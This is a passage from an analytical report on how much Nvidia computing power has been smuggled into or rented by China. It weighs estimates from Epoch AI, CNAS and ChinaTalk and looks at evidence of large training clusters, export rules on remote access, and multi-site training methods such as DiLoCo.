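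For example, 75 sellers with 1,600 chips each would have sold 120,000. Some companies arrange their own smuggling, and Epoch AI assumed that sellers handle about 82% of the trade, which raises the total to about 146,000. The result depends heavily on sales per seller. Estimates of sellers' 2024 sales range from fewer than 8,000 chips, if the number of sellers and the sales per seller are both at the bottom of their ranges, to 1.8 million if both are at the top.

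Reporters spoke to only 25 of the distributors and 11 of the shops, and sellers have reasons to exaggerate their stock. Two sellers may also offer the same chips. For 2024 and 2025 together, the median estimate from this method is about 700,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

### Why the combined figure is so high

Epoch AI gave more weight to the diversion route because indictments name specific quantities. Yet the combined median of 660,000 is much closer to the resale figure of 700,000 than to the diversion figure of 530,000, because Epoch AI repeatedly drew a value from each route and took a weighted average of the two.

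Suppose each route gives an estimate of 300,000, 500,000 or 1.6 million, with equal probability. The median for each route is 500,000, but the median of their simple average is 950,000, because five of the nine possible pairs include at least one estimate of 1.6 million. Averaging also narrows the interval, because a very high estimate from one route is usually paired with a more ordinary one from the other.

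Epoch AI acknowledges both effects. It could instead have treated the two routes as competing estimates and drawn each value from one or the other. The median would then have been between 530,000 and 700,000, with a 90% interval of roughly 200,000 to 2 million. That wider interval seems to reflect what outsiders know more fairly, since the two routes rely on several of the same cases and much of the same journalism.

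### The CNAS and ChinaTalk estimates

Epoch AI built on an earlier study by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. That study, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), gave a median estimate of about 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Its simulation covered small purchases through shell companies and larger ones through real cloud providers that smugglers set up as fronts and used to re-export some of the chips.

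CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. It inferred a total of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024 from the sellers' stated stock, though it called the data patchy and probably unreliable.

ChinaTalk's Aqib Zakaria took the CNAS figure for 2024, counted each chip as one H100e and added a simulation for 2025, which gave the total of 452,000 H100e. Epoch AI compared the results with its own:

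| Median estimate | CNAS (2024) and ChinaTalk (2025) | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 | 169,000 |
| Chips, 2025 | 216,000 | 280,000 |
| Chips, both years | 378,000 | 466,000 |
| H100e, both years | 452,000 | 663,000 |

(The medians for separate years don't add up exactly to the median for both.) Epoch AI's total is 23% higher in chips but 47% higher in H100e, because it assumed a more powerful mix of chips, with fewer old A100s in 2024 and an even split between Hopper and Blackwell chips in 2025.

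The three estimates are within one another's ranges, but this is weak evidence that they are right, because they could easily share the same mistake. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, Epoch AI took much of its resale model from CNAS, and all three relied on similar news reports.

A single case can also change an estimate substantially. In ChinaTalk's estimate, Zakaria's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after the Supermicro indictment, although the smuggling itself had already happened.

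### Chips found inside China

Most cases on Epoch AI's list show chips leaving a supply chain, and an analyst has to infer that they reached China. Two finds in autumn 2026 provide evidence of chips inside China. Reports placed B300s in the network of China Telecom, a state-owned carrier, and Bloomberg traced a GB300 rack in Shanghai to the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte. Gigabyte says it shipped the server to Malaysia, a route that also appears in the customs gap and the airport seizures.

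The United States has not allowed sales of either chip to China, so if the identifications are correct, their presence there is hard to explain legally. Gigabyte's reply is consistent with the discovery, because someone else could have moved the server after it reached Malaysia.

The finds provide little evidence of how many chips are smuggled. A full GB300 rack holds 72 chips, or about 180 H100e, which is less than 0.03% of Epoch AI's median estimate. China Telecom is a more interesting owner than an anonymous reseller because the state controls it, but it also sells cloud services and has ordinary commercial uses for AI chips.

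### Nvidia's position

Nvidia and its CEO, Jensen Huang, long maintained that nobody was diverting the company's most advanced chips to China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). But on 3 December 2026, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it."

Huang said Nvidia had complied with the export rules but could not control what happened further along the supply chain. Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, who sell finished machines to data centres and cloud companies. Nvidia became suspicious of Megaspeed when the company would not let Nvidia's staff inspect some boxed servers, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, but McGuire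 says Megaspeed reportedly kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers.

The admission is credible because it hurts Nvidia, but it adds little to the estimates. The indictments had already made it very likely that chips were being smuggled, and analysts still don't know how many. McGuire notes that senators repeatedly asked how many chips had gone to Megaspeed and that Huang did not tell them. Nvidia's sales and inspection records would probably narrow Epoch AI's range more than any further work on detection rates.

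By Epoch AI's median estimate, smuggled chips make up about a third of the computing power inside China. They are only about 3% of the world's AI computing power, so losing all of those sales would barely affect Nvidia.

### Could smugglers supply one large run?

The Supermicro case suggests that a single smuggling channel can move chips quickly. Servers worth $510 million allegedly reached China within a few weeks. At the average price and chip mix that Epoch AI assumed for the case, they would contain about 16,000 chips, or 29,000 H100e, which is nearly enough for a 100-day training run of 10²⁶ operations. However, the Justice Department refers to several brokers and customers, so the servers probably went to more than one buyer.

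Smaller sellers would be a poor source for a large cluster. One seller told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. At 300 per order, a developer would have to place 1,100 orders to get the 330,000 H100s needed for a training run of 10²⁷ operations. Zakaria also questions how usable smuggled chips are in large clusters, because Nvidia won't service them, though other engineers may be able to.

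A rise in smuggling is weak evidence of a concentrated effort, because Chinese companies short of chips would pay grey-market prices whether or not anyone was planning an unusually large training run. Evidence that one buyer had received tens of thousands of smuggled chips would be much more informative, so reports of a Blackwell cluster at DeepSeek matter more than another increase in the estimate of total chips smuggled into China.

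## How can one tell that scattered chips have been gathered into one cluster?

A report that chips have been gathered into one cluster may mean that one company owns them, that they are at one site, or that they are used for one training run. People often offer evidence for one of these claims as if it proved another. For example, Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* states that DeepSeek trained its R1 model on a cluster of 50,000 Hopper chips (30,000 H20s, 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s). Five months later, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia decries 'far-fetched' reports of smuggling in face of DeepSeek training reports* gave 2,048 H800s for the same model. The smaller number matches the cluster DeepSeek described for V3, the model it built R1 from. The larger one looks like an estimate of all the Hopper chips DeepSeek could use, since few engineers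 would mix H20s with chips that do arithmetic nearly seven times as fast. If so, the first article overstated the cluster by a factor of about 24.

Chips with one owner at one site may not all be used for one training run. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* lists SpaceXAI as the owner of the AI chips at that site but names three users: Anthropic, Cursor and SpaceXAI itself. One owner's chips may also be divided among several clusters. James (2026), in *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center*, relays a report that the Chinese developer Z.ai runs several clusters of 10,000 domestic chips. A single run there would normally use one of those clusters. A developer can also train on rented chips or split a run between sites, so proof of a single run doesn't establish who owns the chips or where they are.

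### What joins the chips

Most AI chips come in servers that hold eight of them, linked by fast connections. Rack-scale systems link more. A GB300 rack like the one Bloomberg traced to Shanghai connects 72 chips, and Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 across 16 racks. The Chinese industry calls such a system a supernode, because software can treat it almost as one large machine.

To join thousands of chips, an operator also needs switches, which pass data between any two machines. Short connections can use copper, but longer ones use glass fibre, with an optical module at each end to turn electrical signals into light and back. Network quality matters because the chips must repeatedly wait for one another. Cunningham (2026) points out in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* that one slow or failed machine can delay thousands of others.

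A large run also needs shared storage for the training data and for checkpoints, the saved copies that let the operator restart after a failure. A checkpoint usually takes 10 to 16 bytes per parameter, or 7 to 11 terabytes for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3. A large cloud company needs far more storage than that for its ordinary business, so storage orders are very weak evidence of a large run.

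Manufacturers increasingly sell the chips and the network together. China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026) reported that almost every big computing vendor at a Shanghai trade fair in July showed one of these systems, called a supernode. One vendor, Sugon, presented the Dawning 8000, which China Daily called the country's first domestically made cluster of 100,000 AI cards. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reported that Huawei has clusters of 15,488 chips that rely on optical links. An order for one of these systems would be better evidence of a cluster than an order for loose chips, because the buyer is paying for the connections too. A display at a trade fair doesn't show that any customer has installed one.

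### How many links a cluster needs

The number of links depends on the layout, but a simple and common design gives a good idea. Suppose every switch has 64 ports and every chip has one connection to the network. Each switch in the first layer gives half its ports to chips and half to switches in the layer above, so that all the chips can send data at full speed at once. The limits are then:

largest cluster with two layers of switches = ports² ÷ 2 = 2,048 chips

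largest cluster with three layers = ports³ ÷ 4 = 65,536 chips

links = chips × layers

Two layers are therefore just enough for a cluster like the one that trained DeepSeek-V3, with 96 switches and 4,096 links. Anyone who wants to join more chips with the same switches has to add a third layer. Compare a buyer who divides 65,536 chips among 32 clusters of that size with a buyer who puts them all in one:

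| | 32 separate clusters | One cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 65,536 | 65,536 |
| Most chips available for one run | 2,048 | 65,536 |
| Switches | 3,072 | 5,120 |
| Links from chips to switches | 65,536 | 65,536 |
| Links between switches | 65,536 | 131,072 |

The two buyers place the same chip order, so an analyst can't use it to tell them apart, but their network orders differ a good deal. The single cluster needs two thirds more switches and twice as many links between them, and these are the long links that usually require optical modules. If the buyer instead used the chips to serve users from fifty buildings, it could manage with much less network capacity.

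A 100-day run of 10²⁷ operations would take 330,000 H100s, too many to connect with three layers of 64-port switches. With 128-port switches, the operator would need about 13,000 switches and a million links.

Real orders are harder to interpret because builders often save money by giving the upper layers less capacity, and larger switches can remove the need for a third layer. A cloud company may also put all its chips on one big network so that it can rent them out in any combination, even if it plans no large training run of its own. A large order for network equipment is therefore good evidence that the chips could work together, but only moderate evidence that they will.

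The number of optical modules a company buys is weak evidence that it has joined Huawei supernodes into one cluster, because most of the modules go inside the supernodes. Forrester's *Huawei Just Raised The Stakes* counts 6,912 modules in one CloudMatrix 384 supernode, or 18 for each AI chip. At that rate, 50,000 chips in 130 supernodes would need about 900,000 modules, but a company that used each supernode separately to serve customers would need nearly as many. To learn whether the supernodes formed one cluster, an analyst would have to know how many switches connected them to one another.

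### What outsiders can see of the network

Customs records are even less helpful for switches than for chips. Switches and optical modules mostly fall under HS heading 8517, along with telephones, routers and mobile network equipment. A Chinese buyer may not need to import them, since Chinese companies are among the world's largest makers of optical modules and Huawei makes its own switches.

Suppliers' accounts report total sales but seldom name the buyers, and Nvidia's latest tables no longer show its networking revenue separately. Tenders from state-owned companies can be more useful because they may list the chips and switches for a single site. An analyst needs both counts for the same buyer, because the amount of networking equipment per chip helps show whether the chips form one cluster. A national rise in switch sales could come from ordinary data centres.

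Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that its researchers study individual data centres mostly through satellite images, permits and company statements. They don't use network orders. They identify the cooling equipment outside a building, estimate how much heat it can remove, and infer the electrical power and then the number of chips. Satellites can't photograph the network cables because they are indoors. Epoch AI's definition of a data centre includes groups of buildings, typically less than 10 kilometres apart, that "may or may not be networked together".

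The best descriptions of networks are in the technical papers that operators publish with their models, after the training run has finished.

### DeepSeek's Blackwells

In December 2025 The Information reported, citing six people with knowledge of the matter, that DeepSeek was developing its next major model with several thousand Blackwell chips. The sources said smugglers first sent the chips to data centres in countries where Nvidia could lawfully sell them, then took the servers apart and brought the pieces into China.

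The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training* adds that Nvidia or its partners installed and tested the servers in Southeast Asia, after which dealers dismantled them, got them through customs under false pretences and reassembled them at facilities in China. The smugglers reportedly preferred eight-chip servers to 72-chip racks because the servers are easier to move, but this leaves the buyer with more machines to connect. If "several thousand" means 4,000, the chips would arrive as 500 separate machines, and DeepSeek would have to supply the network to connect them into a cluster. DeepSeek had already run a cluster of 2,048 chips, so this should be well within its ability.

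Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that it had received no tips about "phantom datacenters" and that such smuggling "seems far-fetched", though it would pursue any tip. It commented only on the alleged method, not on whether DeepSeek had Blackwells. Its chief executive has since accepted that people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips.

On 23 February 2026, an unnamed senior US government official said that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwells and that the chips were probably clustered at its data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026). The government also expected DeepSeek to remove technical traces of American chips.

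The official would not explain how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips. Reuters did not report the number of chips or describe the network. Nvidia declined to comment, and neither DeepSeek nor the Commerce Department responded. The Chinese embassy objected to the politicisation of trade and technology.

The earlier version of the Reuters article, which Deccan Herald carried, described the Blackwells as "likely part of a cluster", which allows for other chips in the same cluster. The later version described them as "likely clustered" at the site. Both phrases are the reporters' paraphrase, so the exact wording is weak evidence.

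Both versions include the word "likely", which could reflect quite different evidence. The government might have had an informant who had seen the cluster. Or it might have known only that DeepSeek had the chips and a data centre in Inner Mongolia, and supposed that the chips were there. The official's account may not be independent of The Information's, since the government could have spoken to some of the same people.

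DeepSeek's job advertisements make a DeepSeek site in Inner Mongolia very likely, but they are not evidence of which chips are in it. Xu (2026), in *Why is DeepSeek Hiring in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia?*, notes that the company was recruiting data-centre engineers in Ulanqab in April. Huawei, Alibaba and Apple have also chosen the city for data centres, and Xu takes no view on whether DeepSeek smuggled chips there.

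If the reports are right, the cluster's 4,000 Blackwells equal 10,000 H100s, at 2.5 H100-equivalents each, or about 0.5% of China's stock. In 100 days they could perform about 3×10²⁵ operations, nine times as many as DeepSeek-V3's pre-training took. That is enough to train a strong model, but the cluster is too small a share of the stock to show that the country is concentrating its chips.

DeepSeek also has Huawei chips. In a leaked transcript of a July 2026 investor meeting, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly said it had received an allocation of about 16,000, which he considered equal to about 4,000 Nvidia Blackwells. Cunningham explains that an operator can't simply combine chips from different makers in one tightly synchronised run, because they use different software, communication systems and number formats. The Huawei chips and DeepSeek's other chips therefore shouldn't be counted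 as one 8,000-Blackwell cluster. Cunningham also finds that the Huawei chips could plausibly handle DeepSeek's inference and much of its later-stage training, but finds no evidence that DeepSeek used them to pre-train V4.

Bloomberg's *DeepSeek, startup chinesa de IA, monta datacenter bilionário de 1 GW* (2026) reported in July that DeepSeek was building a much larger site, a one-gigawatt data centre in Inner Mongolia, and hoped to have part of it running by 2028. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) added that the site would hold at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs. Epoch AI's figures for another site imply that each chip is worth about half an H100, so 160,000 would equal roughly 80,000 H100e. The cluster would also use half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. A delivery of that size to one developer would deserve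 close attention, but so far there is only evidence of a plan.

### The Xinjiang tenders

In July 2025 Bloomberg reported on a search of investment approvals, tender documents and company filings. Its article *China wants to use 115,000 banned Nvidia chips* said that Chinese companies intended to install more than that number in about three dozen data centres in the country's western deserts. According to Tom's Hardware, about 80,500 of the chips were planned for Yiwu, a county in Xinjiang, and Bloomberg reported that operators there meant to house most of the chips in a single compound. At 35% utilisation, 80,500 H100s could perform about 2.4×10²⁶ operations in 100 days, which would have been enough for one large training run.

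The documents didn't explain how the companies would get chips they could not legally buy. US officials who knew of the government's smuggling investigations told Bloomberg they had been unaware of the Xinjiang projects. They believed banned chips were in China but knew of no smuggling network able to direct over 100,000 of them to one place. Bloomberg found no evidence that China had amassed that many, or that smaller numbers had gone to centralised locations.

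Bloomberg approached eight data-centre operators in Yiwu, so the tenders were evidence of a site shared by several operators, who would have had to pool their chips for a single training run. A company can also name the H100 in a planning document because it wants the best chip, or because an ambitious plan helps it win land and cheap electricity.

Later figures suggest that the plans were still largely unfulfilled by mid-2026. Chinese officials measure computing capacity in petaflops (one petaflop is a million billion operations per second), and one H100 supplies about one petaflop at 16-bit precision. The 80,500 chips planned for Yiwu would therefore have supplied about 80,000 petaflops. Yet the regional government hoped to reach only 60,000 petaflops in all of Xinjiang by the end of 2026 (石, 2026, *开局“十五五” 奋楫新征程·聚焦新疆算力产业①丨 算力起势*). In June, the city of Karamay was reported to have the most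 computing capacity in the region, with 20,500 petaflops (袁, 2026, *新疆克拉玛依智能算力规模全疆第一*). Yiwu must therefore have declared less than that, which is at most about a quarter of the capacity planned in the tenders.

Officials might leave banned chips out of a public total, so these figures can't prove that the H100s never arrived. But hiding 80,500 of them would mean hiding more capacity than the whole region hoped to have.

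The known uses don't look like one large run either. Xinhua's *Riding AI boom, NW China emerges as key computing hub* (2026) quoted an official in Hami, the city that governs Yiwu, as saying that three clients were competing for one company's computing power. A scheme that supplies computing from Hami to Chongqing, more than 2,000 kilometres away, had passed 10,000 petaflops by December 2025 and served over a hundred users, including carmakers. These figures come from 金融界's *疆算入渝”算力交付，中国移动—阿里云智算中心项目在伊吾县开工* (2026), an AI-generated summary of state television news.

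Construction continues in Yiwu, where China Mobile and Alibaba Cloud broke ground on 9 September 2026 on what 金融界 describes as the largest project in the local computing park. 华龙网, Chongqing's official news site, confirms the event in *疆算入渝”算力交付暨中国移动—阿里云智算中心项目开工活动在新疆哈密举行* (2026). If the largest project was only beginning fourteen months after Bloomberg's investigation, the large compound of 2025 had probably not filled up with H100s.

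### Huawei's campus at Horinger

Nobody has tried to hide the large concentration of chips at Huawei's Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia. Local officials held a ceremony when land clearing began in October 2023, and the first AI building was running by June 2025. In satellite images, Cottier and Bye found four buildings with enough cooling for AI chips. They treated a building as operational if it looked finished and showed signs of use, such as water vapour above a cooling tower or the coloured blur of a turning fan.

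Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* shows how the estimated capacity grew:

| Date | Buildings running | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 1 | 19,000 |
| May 2026 | 2 | 41,000 |
| August 2026 | 3 | 81,000 |
| December 2026 (projected) | 4 | 104,000 |
| February 2028 (projected) | 5 | 141,000 |

The estimate of 81,000 H100e is based on about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 of the older 910Bs. Cottier and Bye inferred the chip types from what Huawei was selling four months before each building opened, and the number of chips from the cooling and the reported share of racks in use. The range around the estimate is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000 H100e, because it rests on these inferences rather than a count of the chips.

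Horinger was estimated at about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest American site. Colossus 2 has since grown to nearly 1.5 million H100 equivalents (H100e), which lowers the figure to 5–6%. Horinger may not be the largest site in China either. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* lists another campus in Inner Mongolia at 123,000 H100e and speculates that ByteDance may own and use it.

Satellite images and Huawei's disclosures are good evidence that the Horinger chips share an owner and a site, but there is little evidence that they are used together in one training run. Huawei's documents mention supernode servers for large-model training and inference, but Cottier and Bye think the campus probably serves many kinds of users. The operating buildings are also in two separate zones, and the images can't show whether a fast network connects them. The newest building alone has about 40,000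 H100e, enough for roughly 1.2×10²⁶ operations in 100 days if Huawei used all of it for one run.

Construction can also give early warning. At Horinger, twenty months passed between the clearing of the land and the first sign of operation, far longer than the delay in most customs or company data. An operator who put a new network into an existing building would give no such warning.

### Meituan's disclosed run

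The clearest claim of a single training run on a large Chinese cluster comes from Meituan, a food-delivery company. In June 2026 it said it had trained its LongCat-2.0 model on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. It arranged them in groups of up to 48 machines, with fast connections inside each group and a specialised network between groups, and reported that this layout raised training speed by about 30%.

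Cunningham checked whether the claim was plausible. The model has about 48 billion active parameters and was trained on over 35 trillion tokens, which takes about 10²⁵ operations. Meituan said that its chips had less memory than an H800, which rules out Huawei's newer chips and suggests the Ascend 910B or a similar chip. If so, 50,000 chips would need about 33 days to train the model. The account is consistent, but Meituan didn't publish the run's duration or the chips' utilisation, and no outsider has confirmed the size of the cluster.

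| Case | One owner? | One site? | One run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's Blackwells | Probably under DeepSeek's control | Probably, according to one US official | Possibly; the official said only that they trained one model |
| Yiwu, Xinjiang | No, several operators | Planned, but declared capacity is far smaller | No evidence |
| Horinger | Yes, Huawei | Yes, in satellite images | No evidence; probably many users |
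| Meituan's cluster | Not established | Probably, given the network | Yes, by Meituan's own account |

An Ascend 910B does about a third as much arithmetic as an H100, so Meituan's 50,000 chips equal about 16,000 H100s, less than 1% of China's stock. Horinger has about five times that capacity, but there is no sign that it is being used for a single model. Meituan's run was far too small to count as a concentrated national effort, and outsiders learned the size of its cluster only because the company chose to announce it.

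## Must the chips be in one place, or in the country at all?

Chinese companies can train models on chips in other countries, which an analyst who counts only China's chip imports will miss. A developer can also split one training run between several data centres, so an analyst who looks only for a single huge site may miss it.

### Rented chips in Southeast Asia

ByteDance's plans in Malaysia show how a company can use chips in another country. The Standard's *China's ByteDance gets access to top Nvidia AI chips, WSJ reports* relays a Wall Street Journal report that ByteDance is working with Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian firm, to deploy about 36,000 B200s in Malaysia. Aolani buys the servers from Aivres, which assembles them. Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* adds that Aolani would own and run the cluster, which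 would have 500 racks of 72 chips each.

At 2.5 H100e per chip, the full cluster would have about 90,000 H100e, slightly more than Huawei's campus at Horinger. It could perform about 2.7×10²⁶ operations in 100 days at 35% utilisation. But Aolani told the Journal that it was operating with about $100 million of hardware, while the whole plan could cost more than $2.5 billion. If the existing hardware was of the same kind, Aolani had about 20 of the 500 racks. The figure of 36,000 chips is therefore evidence of a plan, much like the chip counts in the Xinjiang tenders, although Aolani could buy its chips legally.

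Other Chinese companies have made similar arrangements. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Tencent agreed in December 2025 to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, and that Alibaba and ByteDance have used Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia to train their latest language models. It also reports that at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities have sought restricted American technology through foreign cloud services, though this count doesn't show how many obtained it.

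Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, may have used chips outside China for its Kimi K3 model. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, said that Moonshot had acquired GB300 servers and had also used GB300s in Thailand, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*. Kratsios did not say how much of the training took place in Thailand.

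Developers can take their training data to chips in another country. Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025) describes a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of training data, planning to build models on Nvidia chips there and take the models home. At about four bytes per token, the text that DeepSeek-V3 was trained on would take up roughly 60 terabytes, which fits on a few large drives, and the finished model would fit on one. Because the chips stay in Malaysia, they would not appear in China's import figures.

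### How much capacity is for rent

King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a newsletter post from 22 May, estimated how much American-designed computing power Chinese companies could rent. King started with Epoch AI's sales figures for Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon chips and removed the capacity that was not available:

| Step | H100e remaining |
|---|---|
| Chips sold from 2022 to the end of 2025 | 20 million |
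| Remove sales to China and to companies that don't rent out computing power | 16 million |
| Remove capacity that American frontier laboratories use | 11 million |
| Remove more of the smaller buyers' chips | 9 million |

The 9 million figure is an upper bound, since other customers around the world rent from the same providers. King's lower bound, based on press reports of actual rentals, is about 670,000 H100e, and King thinks the true figure is probably close to that. ChinaTalk's median was about 1 million, but its range started at 600,000, so the two estimates are compatible. Both rely on reports of known projects, so they are not fully independent.

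King writes that even a modest share of the American cloud could raise China's computing power by more than 60%. If he means the 670,000 H100e, his percentage implies that China has only about 1.1 million H100e of its own. That is close to Epoch AI's ownership figure, which leaves out smuggled chips. The rented capacity would add only about a third to the 2 million H100e that are inside China according to other estimates.

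If one developer had all 670,000 chips, it could perform about 2×10²⁷ operations in 100 days. In practice, rival companies rent the chips from different providers in several countries.

### What American rules permit in December 2026

Until November 2026, American export rules did not stop a foreign data centre from renting advanced chips to a Chinese company. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a law firm's summary, traces this to an official opinion from 2009, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud is not an export. However, the 2023 controls on companies with Chinese headquarters still applied to buying chips abroad, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* points out. ByteDance could therefore rent B200s from Aolani in Malaysia but needed a licence to buy its own there.

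The rule that took effect on 19 November ended most of this freedom. Its licensing threshold is about 300 B200s, so five of Aolani's planned racks would exceed it. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), officials will review applications case by case, and data centres that already serve Chinese companies on this scale have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. A data centre that bought chips for other customers also needs a licence if it later starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those choosing videos for a social media feed.

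The exemption is harder to apply to a company like ByteDance, which runs both recommender systems and language models, because officials would have to know what the chips were used for as well as who was renting them.

It is less clear whether the rule covers data centres inside the United States. BIS describes it as a control on overseas data centres, but also refers to data centres "wherever located". Wiley thinks the rule narrows the old view of cloud computing without completely overturning it. A separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would treat remote access itself as an export. The House of Representatives has passed it, but it is not yet law.

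International Business Times' *Chinese AI Firms Rush to Secure Nvidia Computing Power Overseas* (2026) reported on 12 November that Chinese companies were hurrying to secure foreign computing capacity before a crackdown. Companies stockpile chips for the same reason, but computing time can't be stored, so a five-year contract is of little use if the provider loses the right to serve the customer after three months.

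### Who can see a rented cluster

A rented cluster may be no easier to identify in Nvidia's accounts than in Chinese import records, because Nvidia's direct customer for the ByteDance cluster would probably be the server maker, Aivres. Malaysian import figures would include the servers but not the name of the Chinese user.

The cloud provider knows much more. It knows which company pays, how many chips that company has reserved, and for how long. Because it runs the network, it also knows how the chips are connected, which is the hardest part for outsiders to establish. It may not know what the customer is computing, but a customer that keeps tens of thousands of connected chips busy for three months is probably training a model.

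Much of this information never reaches a government. King knows of no provider that tells the US government how much computing power Chinese customers rent. The Cloud Security Act, a bill from June 2026, would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). Licence applications under the November rule should reveal more, at least about the providers that comply.

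Several parties can also cut off a rented cluster. The provider can end the service, the United States can refuse a licence or stop further chip sales, and the host government can enforce its own rules. Malaysia has strong reasons to cooperate with Washington. *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that the country attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of data-centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026, and that the new rule could endanger projects that depend on Chinese demand. The day before the rule took effect, the trade minister said data-centre operators should comply with it, according to AsiaOne.

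### Would a state put its most important run abroad?

A company has good reason to train abroad, where it can use Blackwells that it can't lawfully buy at home. If a government considered a training run vital to national security, doing it abroad would mean accepting that a foreign company could observe the run, Washington could interrupt it, and the unfinished model would sit on foreign machines. Saving regular copies of the model would limit the loss from an interruption, but the organisers would still need another cluster to continue on. Under a rule in effect since November, they would also need an American licence or a provider willing to break the rule.

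A state-directed run is therefore much more likely to take place inside China, even on slower chips. This is less true of a company's commercial effort. ByteDance and Alibaba have already accepted the risks of training abroad, and one of them might do its largest run there too.

The contracts look more like ordinary business than preparation for one run. The Carnegie Endowment reports that Chinese customers have reserved much of the Southeast Asian capacity for five to seven years, and a 100-day run would take up only about 5% of that time. But a developer that wanted to train a series of very large models might sign the same contracts.

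Foreign capacity could also help a domestic run indirectly. If Chinese companies moved 300,000 H100e of inference work to Malaysia, they would free the same amount of computing power at home. An analyst should therefore include rented chips when estimating what China could spare for a large run, even if the run itself is unlikely to use them.

### Why joint training needs fast links

Developers sometimes use several sites because no single site has enough power or chips. Usually each site holds a complete copy of the model and trains it on a different share of the data. After every step, the sites exchange the adjustments they calculated and average them, which keeps the copies identical. Splitting one copy between distant sites is much harder, because the chips would have to exchange results many times within each step.

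DeepSeek's technical report on V3 gives enough detail to estimate how fast the links must be. For most of the run, each step covered 15,360 sequences of about 4,000 tokens and took about 20 seconds. The model has 671 billion parameters, so at two bytes each the adjustments come to about 1.3 terabytes. Suppose that DeepSeek had divided its 2,048 chips equally between two sites, and that the chips stopped work during each exchange. The run would have taken longer by these amounts:

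| Speed of the link, each way | Exchange after every step | Exchange after every 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 55 times as long | 11% longer |
| 100 gigabits per second | 6 times as long | 1% longer |
| 1 terabit per second | 54% longer | 0.1% longer |
| 10 terabits per second | 5% longer | Almost no change |

A pair of modern optical fibres can carry more than 10 terabits per second, so a large company with its own fibre between two campuses could exchange adjustments after every step. Software can also send some of the data while the chips keep computing, which shortens the pause. A larger cluster needs a faster link, because ten times as many chips would finish the same step in about two seconds.

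Answering users requires far less communication between sites than training does. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes using this difference to verify a treaty. Inspectors could limit the connections between groups of, for example, 128 chips, so that they could carry text for users but not training updates.

### Less frequent exchanges

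The right-hand column of the table describes DiLoCo, a method that Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023. Each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for several hundred steps. The groups then average the changes to their copies and continue from a shared model. In the main experiment, eight groups communicated 500 times less than in ordinary training and produced a model of about the same quality.

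The largest model in those experiments had 400 million parameters, less than a thousandth of DeepSeek-V3's total, so the result doesn't establish that a frontier developer would lose nothing. Copies that train separately become different, and averaging them can lose some of what each has learned. If a developer had to do 10% more computation to compensate, a 100-day run equivalent to 10²⁷ ordinary operations would need about 360,000 H100s instead of 330,000. If the sites work at different speeds, the faster ones must also wait or take a larger share of the data.

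Scher and Thiergart expect developers to do their large training runs in a few large data centres if no agreement restricts them. A developer with enough chips and power at one site has little reason to take on the extra engineering of splitting a run across sites.

### The largest known multi-site runs

Developers seldom disclose how many sites they used, so nobody can reliably rank the largest multi-site runs. Google's 2023 report on its Gemini models is one of the clearest accounts. Google trained the largest model, Gemini Ultra, on chips in several data centres and found its own network fast enough for ordinary synchronised training. Epoch AI estimates that the run took about 5×10²⁵ operations, 15 times as many as DeepSeek-V3's pre-training. OpenAI said in 2025 that it had also trained GPT-4.5 across several data centres.

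Published runs over slower public connections have been much smaller. In 2024 the American company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on machines spread over three continents. It used a version of DiLoCo and reported that the chips were computing 83% of the time. Training on one trillion tokens took about 6×10²² operations, roughly a fiftieth of the number used to train DeepSeek-V3.

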